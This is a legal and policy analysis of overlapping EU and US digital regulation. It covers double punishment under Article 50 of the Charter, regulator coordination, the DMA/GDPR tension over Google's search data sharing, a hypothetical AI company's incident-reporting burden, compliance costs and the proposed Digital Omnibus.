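Even authorities that consult one another may both want to fine the firm. Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out *ne bis in idem*, the right not to be tried or punished twice for the same facts. It applies to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal, which would include most large fines under competition and digital law. An order that only requires a firm to change its conduct is not normally a punishment. An authority that mainly wants the firm to redesign its product can therefore often avoid the problem by leaving the fine to another authority.

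The Court of Justice set out the present test in two judgments of 22 March 2022. The first concerned the Belgian postal company bpost, which the postal regulator had fined €2.3 million over a system of discounts. The competition authority later fined it about €37.4 million over the same system. A court annulled the postal fine because the discounts were not discriminatory. The annulment was final, and Article 50 also protects a firm that has been cleared.

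The Court held that the test is whether the facts are the same, meaning that they involve the same firm and are inseparably linked in time and place. It does not matter whether the two laws describe the offence differently or protect different interests. Previously, the test in competition cases also required both laws to protect the same legal interest, which made it easier to punish a firm twice.

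A second penalty for the same facts can still be lawful if it meets strict conditions:

- The law provides for both penalties, in rules clear enough for a firm to foresee them.
- The two laws pursue different aims that complement each other.
- The authorities coordinate their cases and bring them close together in time.
- The penalties together are no heavier than the seriousness of the offence justifies.

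In bpost's case, the competition authority had taken the postal fine into account when it calculated its own.

The second judgment, *Nordzucker*, concerned a sugar cartel. In 2010 the Austrian authority asked its courts to act over a telephone call about the Austrian market. The German authority punished the cartel in 2014, while the Austrian case was still running. The Court told the Austrian judges to check whether the German decision had already covered the cartel's effects in Austria. If it had, Austria could not punish the companies again. Both authorities were applying the same ban for the same purpose, so they had no complementary aims that could justify a second penalty.

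Under *Nordzucker*, the Commission's territorial splits can also help avoid double punishment. If the Commission had fined Meta over WhatsApp for effects in every country except Italy, and AGCM had fined it for effects in Italy, both fines could probably have stood because they punished effects in different places. If both fines had covered Italy, the first decision to become final would have blocked the other.

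An authority that fines a company first can still lose its fine if another authority's fine for the same acts becomes final earlier. Italy's AGCM fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 under consumer law for rigging diesel emissions tests, and German prosecutors fined the group €1 billion in 2018. Volkswagen accepted the German fine, which became final while its Italian appeal was still running. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the Italian fine could not stand if it punished the same acts, and it saw no sign that the two authorities had coordinated.

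In two other Italian disputes, TikTok would have a stronger double-punishment defence than OpenAI. If Ireland's data protection authority fined OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT, the annulled Italian fine would probably not protect the company. The Court of Rome ruled only that the Garante had no power to decide, so nobody has yet cleared or punished OpenAI on the facts. TikTok could face a second fine from AGCOM, which considered AGCM's consumer-law case over harmful content to be a DSA matter. De Gregorio and Vicinanza warn that such disputes could expose a platform to double sanctions. The two laws' different aims would help AGCOM defend a second fine, but the authorities would find it hard to show that they had coordinated while disputing which of them had the power to act.

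### Apple's two fines

The Commission has fined Apple a total of €2.34 billion under both competition law and the DMA for "anti-steering" rules, which stop app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers outside Apple's App Store.

| | Competition fine | DMA fine |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 4 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 |
| Provision | Article 102 TFEU | Article 5(4) of the DMA |
| Apps covered | Music streaming, such as Spotify | All apps in the App Store |
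| Latest or earliest conduct covered | No later than 4 March 2024 | No earlier than 7 March 2024, when the duty began |
| Amount | €1.84 billion | €500 million |

Schrepel and de Boiscuillé describe the Commission's two decisions against Apple as repeated prosecution of the same category of violation. They accept that the difference in scope and period matters to *ne bis in idem*, and they do not allege a breach of Article 50. The dates alone give the Commission a strong defence. The first decision could punish Apple only for its conduct up to the date of that decision, and the DMA duty began three days later. Article 50 does not protect a firm that continues a practice after a decision, because the continued conduct consists of new acts. Even if the periods had overlapped, the facts could have been the same only for music apps.

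Even if a court treated the facts as the same, the rules would still be foreseeable, because the DMA leaves Article 102 in force. Under the DMA's preamble, the Commission should take account of earlier final fines for the same facts. Coordination should be easy to show, since one institution handled both cases and decided them less than 14 months apart.

The condition about complementary aims would cause the most argument. EU lawmakers wrote that the DMA has a different aim from competition law and is meant to keep markets open and fair whether or not a gatekeeper is dominant. If a court agreed with Schrepel and de Boiscuillé that the two laws have become interchangeable, it might find that their aims are not complementary and treat the fines like two cartel fines for the same effects. Their argument about the DMA's validity could then help any gatekeeper the Commission had fined under both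 laws for the same facts.

A court would also ask whether the total of €2.34 billion matched the seriousness of the offence, even though it is less than 1% of Apple's annual worldwide turnover. About €1.8 billion of the first fine was a lump sum that the Commission added to deter Apple and others. Apple could argue that the first fine had already covered deterrence, and the Commission could answer that it had not been enough to make Apple comply. Apple appealed against both decisions, and it could invoke Article 50 only after one of them became final.

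The Commission's two current cases about publishers and Google should raise less difficulty. It is examining under the DMA how Google demotes certain news sites in search results, and under Article 102 how Google uses publishers' articles in AI answers. The victims and the search engine are the same, but the conduct is different. The Commission can keep the conduct separate by not relying on lower rankings as part of the abuse in the AI case.

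### The forums for coordination

Authorities that enforce the same law have networks with real powers. Members of the European Competition Network can exchange confidential evidence, and the European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between its members with binding decisions. Coordination between authorities that enforce different laws is much weaker.

The DMA High-Level Group brings together the European networks for competition, data protection, consumer protection, telecoms and media. It can advise the Commission and encourage consistent interpretation, but it cannot assign a case or settle a dispute. The group's paper on AI ends with a proposal to "explore possible mechanisms of effective cooperation", including in enforcement. For now, the group remains mainly a place for regulators to compare views, which is much more useful before cases begin than once two authorities want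 the same case.

Joint guidelines can do more to prevent conflict, because firms can read them before designing a product. On 9 October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact. De Streel and Monti welcome the draft but say it leaves unclear whether authorities will presume that a gatekeeper following its recommendations has complied. They add that one paragraph seems to treat consultation between regulators as optional, although the Court's case law makes it essential for upholding a second penalty. Guidelines also cannot change the law, which a court may interpret differently.

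The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, has proposed a wider network called Digital Clearing House 2.0 to help regulators that enforce different laws exchange information. De Streel and Monti support closer cooperation but worry that understaffed regulators will spread their experts over too many networks. They also expect the supervisor to focus on privacy, although a useful network would have to weigh it against other aims, such as opening markets to rivals.

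In the longer term they favour a single EU agency for digital enforcement, which might handle the DMA, competition law and consumer law together. De Gregorio and Vicinanza also consider this option, as well as a less drastic EU regulation that would align procedures and create a binding way to resolve conflicts between authorities. A single agency could stop the Commission and AGCM from running parallel cases, but if it didn't cover data protection, it would still have to consult the data protection authorities under the *Meta* judgment.

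A smaller reform would help sooner. De Streel and Monti suggest a permanent secretariat for cooperation between digital regulators and a legal power to exchange confidential information. Without that power, one authority can tell another that it has a concern but may be unable to share the documents behind it, which makes it hard to decide who has the stronger case.

### How American enforcers divide cases

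The US Department of Justice and the FTC divide competition investigations by informal agreement, usually according to which agency knows the industry better. In June 2024 they reportedly agreed that the Department of Justice would examine the chipmaker Nvidia, while the FTC would examine Microsoft and OpenAI.

State attorneys general do not need federal permission to bring competition cases. Two months after the Department of Justice sued Google over search, a group of states filed its own suit, and one judge heard the two together. Some federal statutes, however, set an order of priority. Under COPPA, the children's privacy law, a state cannot sue a company over a violation that the federal government is already pursuing against it. That limit does not apply to Florida's suit against OpenAI, because Florida sued under state law.

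American law offers a firm less protection against repeated penalties than Article 50 does. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy rarely covers civil penalties. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 that, even in criminal cases, a state and the federal government may each prosecute the same act. Companies therefore often try to settle with many enforcers at once. If OpenAI cannot do that, each state suing it could impose its own penalties over the design of one chatbot.

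## Conflicting duties and repeated reporting for the same firm

Even without being fined twice, a company may object that the laws conflict or repeat one another. The remedy depends on which of three problems the company faces. Two duties contradict each other if a company cannot obey one without breaking the other, so a court or the legislature has to decide which gives way. Two duties are in tension if they call for different things but a company can still satisfy both, and regulators can help by describing how. If the laws require a company to report the same information twice, a shared form may be enough.

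Companies have a reason to describe duties that are only in tension as contradictory, because a contradiction is a better argument for dropping one of them. The FTC similarly presents Colorado's AI law as contradicting federal law, although a developer that disclosed its adjustments could probably comply with both.

EU lawmakers tried to prevent contradictions with the GDPR by stating that the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act apply "without prejudice" to it. In *Without Prejudice to What?*, Wünschelbaum points out that the phrase stops the newer laws from displacing the GDPR but does not explain how both can govern the same data. He thinks regulators should balance the competing duties within the GDPR, for example by considering a company's other legal duties when they judge whether its interest in using data is legitimate.

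### Google's search data

The DMA requires Google to share search and click data with rival search engines after anonymising its users' personal data. Google's first offer, in March 2024, included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, which summarises the Commission's reasoning. Only one company took a licence, and it acquired a small sample.

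In *The DMA Compliance Trap*, a paper for a network of free-market think tanks, Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) argue that a company cannot meet the DMA's requirement of openness and the GDPR's requirement of restraint at the same time. Google argues more precisely that data must be anonymous before it leaves the company, so a recipient's promise not to identify anyone cannot make up for weak anonymisation. Rivals have their own search records, often about the same people, and Google doubts that anyone could reliably catch a rival that matched those records to the shared data. It told reporters in April 2026 that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries in the proposed dataset to named users.

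The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 requires a different method. Google must remove account names, IP addresses and exact times, then check each part of a query rather than the whole query. A word, name or address passes if more than 50 signed-in users have included it in their searches, and Google drops the record if any part fails. This test removes 10 to 20% of unique queries. "Bus from Dundrum to Red Cow" would probably pass even if only one person had ever typed it, while a query containing a private home address usually would not. Google must also drop unusually long queries and report location and device only for groups of at least 1,000 users, which removes some more.

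Contracts are meant to deal with the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data apart from their other records, may not try to identify anyone and must delete it after 13 months. They may use it to improve search but not to train general-purpose AI models, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. An independent auditor must check their safeguards before they receive any data and every year afterwards. The small search engines that the DMA is supposed to help therefore bear part of the cost of reconciling the two laws.

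The evidence about the risk comes largely from the two sides in the dispute. According to the Commission, Google used 10 to 15 engineers and a lot of computing power, picked worst-case queries and did not show that it could identify people at scale. The Commission also tightened the draft after Google's first tests. When its own experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person, they were right as little as 10% of the time for queries on similar topics in groups of 1,000. But Google found a mistake in their report, which gave a 20% success rate for very similar queries in groups of 5,000 when the true figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error. Linking very similar queries reveals less than linking unrelated ones, such as searches for an illness, a surname and a street. People were identified by linking unrelated queries in the search records that AOL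 released in 2006.

Public comments are also a poor guide, because Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gave the Commission qualified support. In a letter of May 2026 its chair, Anu Talus (2026), accepted that contracts could reduce the risk that remained after the data was changed, provided that those changes achieved most of the reduction in risk and the final risk was insignificant in practice. The board did not endorse the draft as a whole and warned that the method might not be enough in other cases. It also noted that the DMA requires Google to anonymise only the person searching. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, his name can stay, but the GDPR still protects him, and the search engine that receives the data is responsible for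 complying.

On this evidence, the two laws are in tension but do not contradict each other, because the DMA itself requires anonymisation. It is still unclear how strict that requirement is. *Anonymisation, Two Ways*, in the newsletter digidata, asks whether the DMA is acquiring its own meaning of the word. If a court preferred Google's stricter reading, it would find that the Commission had misread the DMA, and the Commission would need a new method. In practice, the two laws could still come close to contradicting each other, since the strict version of the dataset attracted only one customer.

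Google appealed on 29 September 2026, saying that the Commission was making it share "private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The Commission replies that rivals will receive individual queries, with at most three linked together, rather than anyone's search history. *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the order. That request matters most in the short term, because sharing is due to start in January 2027 and annulling the order years later could not undo a disclosure.

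### Rival assistants on Android

From July 2027, people with Android phones should be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and have it do things in other apps, such as booking a taxi. Năsulea and Năsulea argue that the duty to allow this is "structurally irreconcilable" with the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to limit the ways an attacker could get in. An assistant with access to the microphone and screen can also see private messages and bank details, and its maker may have weaker security than Google. They point to the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update from a trusted security company crashed Windows computers around the world.

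That goes too far. The DMA requires only the same access that Gemini has, and any assistant that listens for a wake word needs the microphone. If some form of access is too dangerous for any assistant, Google can remove it from Gemini as well and comply with both laws. The DMA also lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate security measures if it can justify them. The main duties in the Cyber Resilience Act apply only from December 2027, when makers of rival assistants will have to meet them too.

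The critics have a stronger case about what assistants may become. A permission that is harmless while an assistant reads out a calendar is riskier once the assistant can move money without asking. The European Commission promised "robust safeguards" for privacy and device security in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It can reopen a DMA decision if the facts change, but the risky access may already be in use by then.

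Năsulea and Năsulea would give every developer basic access and reserve deep access for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act. Users could refuse deep access. This seems a reasonable way to satisfy both laws, provided that Google does not run the certification, since it would then be vetting its own competitors. Something similar already works for simpler devices. *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition* (Bologa, 2026) describes how Apple now forwards iPhone notifications to other companies' watches in the EU if the user agrees. The watchmaker may not use them for advertising, profiling or training AI models. An agent is harder to limit this way because its purpose is to act inside other apps.

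### The joint guidelines

Under the draft DMA and GDPR guidelines from the European Commission and EDPB (2025), a gatekeeper should anonymise search data using whichever effective method keeps the data most useful. The draft allows contracts to cover the remaining risk but not to replace changes to the data. The July decision closely follows this approach. The draft also repeats that messaging services that must connect with one another should exchange only the data they need.

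The draft does not help much with Android. Developers cannot use it to find out how much of the screen an assistant may read. ICLE, an American research centre critical of the DMA, objects that the draft omits Article 6(7), the duty behind the Android decision, as if access to a phone's features raised no serious privacy questions.

In *Commission and EDPB publish contributions* (2026), the European Commission promised a final text in the last quarter of 2026. Bologa was still citing the draft on 28 October. A company designing a consent screen now should treat the draft as a good indication of what both enforcers want, not as a settled rule.

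### One intrusion under five reporting laws

A company can file incident reports under one law without breaking another, so any complaint has to be about repetition. A hypothetical case shows how much repetition there is.

A hypothetical AI company has its European headquarters in Dublin, annual revenue above $500 million and an assistant that searches the web. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and its model is powerful enough to fall under the strictest duties in the AI Act and under US state laws on frontier models. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that an intruder has altered the model's weights. The assistant has been giving strangers other customers' names, addresses and chats.

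| Law | Who receives the report | Trigger | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (cybersecurity) | National cybersecurity authority or response team | A significant incident at a covered firm, here a search engine | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a final report a month later | Whether the act was malicious, its severity, technical traces, root cause |
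| GDPR | Irish Data Protection Commission | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Kinds and numbers of people and records, likely consequences, remedies |
| AI Act | AI Office | A serious incident, for example a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; five days under the Code for a serious cybersecurity breach | The model's part in the events, the harm, corrective measures |
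| RAISE Act (New York) | New office in the state's financial regulator | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description |
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use |

The American laws would not apply on the first day. In California, tampering with a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and New York's final text largely follows California's. A leak of a million private chats would not count. But if the company learned on 10 March that a stalker had used a leaked address to find and injure a woman, it would have good reason to report to both states.

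| Date in 2027 | Report due | What is repeated | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | NIS2 warning | Nothing | Suspected attack |
| Thursday 4 March | NIS2 notification | The basic account | Severity and technical traces |
| Thursday 4 March | GDPR notification | The basic account and the steps taken | Numbers of people and records |
| Saturday 6 March | First report to the AI Office | The basic account, the harm and the steps taken | How the model was involved |
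| Saturday 13 March | New York | The basic account | The injury, and why the incident qualifies |
| Thursday 25 March | California | Nearly everything in the New York report | Any link to internal use |
| Sunday 4 April | Final NIS2 report | Most earlier facts | Root cause |

The company would file seven reports with five authorities in five weeks, and the AI Office would expect updates and a final report after that. If the intruder had got in through a flaw in the company's app, the Cyber Resilience Act could require another set of reports, with the first also due within 24 hours. The company would also have to warn the affected customers under the GDPR and American state laws on data breaches.

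Only the New York and California reports are nearly identical, so there is much less duplication than you might expect from the number of reports. The cybersecurity team needs technical traces to protect other targets, the Irish regulator needs to know how many people are at risk, and the AI Office needs to know whether other models could fail in the same way. The company can write one account of the events and attach it to every form, but it must keep the versions consistent, because a careless sentence in one could become evidence in another case.

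The timing is harder, because two reports are due on the same Thursday, when the engineers who understand the attack are probably still trying to stop it. NIS2 already limits the risk of double fines by barring a cybersecurity authority from fining a company for conduct that a data protection authority has fined.

### Repeated risk assessments

Companies also repeat work before anything goes wrong. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form in September, conclude that a very large platform or search engine that finds a systemic risk under the DSA will probably also need a data protection impact assessment. The company in the example might therefore assess the risk of the same chat leak under the DSA, the GDPR and, for its model, the AI Act.

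Graux and colleagues looked for such overlaps around the AI Act in their 2025 study for the European Parliament. They favoured starting with joint guidance and closer cooperation between authorities, then making light amendments, and redesigning digital law more broadly only in the longer term. Their study compares legal texts, so it can show where a company may have to repeat work but not how many hours that takes.

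de Streel and Monti would go further with the platform laws. They want common definitions and technical standards where the DMA and the DSA both require transparency, for example about rankings. They also suggest that the Commission use evidence from DSA risk assessments in DMA investigations. That could spare a company a second request for the same documents, but it might also make the documents less useful. A company that expects the Commission to use its risk assessment in another case has a reason to write a less candid one.

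### What compliance costs

There is little evidence on compliance costs, and most of it covers one law at a time. The Commission based its 2021 estimates for the AI Act on a study it had commissioned, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS. The researchers listed the tasks the law would require and multiplied the hours by wages. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. These figures are all forecasts based on a draft of the law.

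The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the study in 2021 to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that their highest figure, an extra 17%, applied only to high-risk systems at companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

In 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, estimated the direct cost of EU digital rules to American companies at $2.2 billion a year. Its headline figure of up to $97.6 billion included items such as possible fines and lost revenue. Neither figure measures how much work companies did twice.

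There is better evidence on the GDPR alone. Demirer and colleagues (2024) studied a large cloud provider's records and found that two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. They estimated that the law had made data about 20% more expensive. The study measured what firms actually did, but the effect includes the cost of protecting people as lawmakers intended, and the study did not measure the effect of overlaps with other laws.

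If each of the invented company's seven reports took 40 hours and a third of that work was repetition, the company would waste about 93 of 280 hours, or roughly €9,300 at €100 an hour. That is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The repetition would be a greater burden for a small firm with one lawyer, but that firm would also owe fewer reports, because the state laws and the strictest AI Act duties would not normally apply to it.

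### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 were one part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus. A companion proposal from November 2025, which covers data, privacy and cybersecurity, contains the main remedy for repeated reports. Companies could report an incident once through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The system would pass the report to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours and require companies to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to create a high risk for people. The current rules apply until Parliament and the Council adopt these changes and ENISA has built the system.

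The proposed single entry point would save the invented company only one report. The company could combine its two reports of 4 March, which would cut the total from seven to six. It would still have to report separately to the AI Office, because the proposal does not connect the AI Act to the entry point, and the EU cannot change what New York and California require. Adding the AI Act would be an obvious improvement.

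To simplify the law, the proposal would also repeal a 2019 regulation on fairness between platforms and businesses. De Streel and Monti think this may be justified, because the DMA already covers gatekeepers and smaller platforms would have less work. But the DMA takes its definition of a search engine from that regulation, and the Commission relied on the definition to let chatbots receive Google's search data. Lawmakers would have to keep the definition in force elsewhere, or the repeal would reopen the question of whether chatbots can receive that data, which took the Commission months to answer.

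The most serious objection to simplification is that it can lower protection. In the EDPB (2026) annual report, the data protection authorities accepted the aim but insisted that simplification must not amount to deregulation. In a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, announced in the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026), they backed the longer deadline and higher threshold for reporting breaches, but raised serious concerns and urged lawmakers to reject a narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, information would not be personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could.

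The Commission says the change only writes recent court judgments into the law, while the authorities think it goes well beyond them. It would also affect the dispute over search data. A rival that could not identify the people in Google's dataset would have fewer duties towards them, and they would have fewer rights against it. That would ease the tension between the DMA and the GDPR by narrowing the GDPR's scope.

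If companies filed one form instead of two, every authority would still get the facts. The data protection authorities also accept raising the threshold for reporting, but that could keep some breaches from regulators, because the company that suffered the breach would decide whether the risk was high. If a chatbot showed ten people one another's messages, its owner might reasonably decide that the risk was not high and not report it. But if thirty companies reported similar small breaches, a regulator could notice that they all used the same model.
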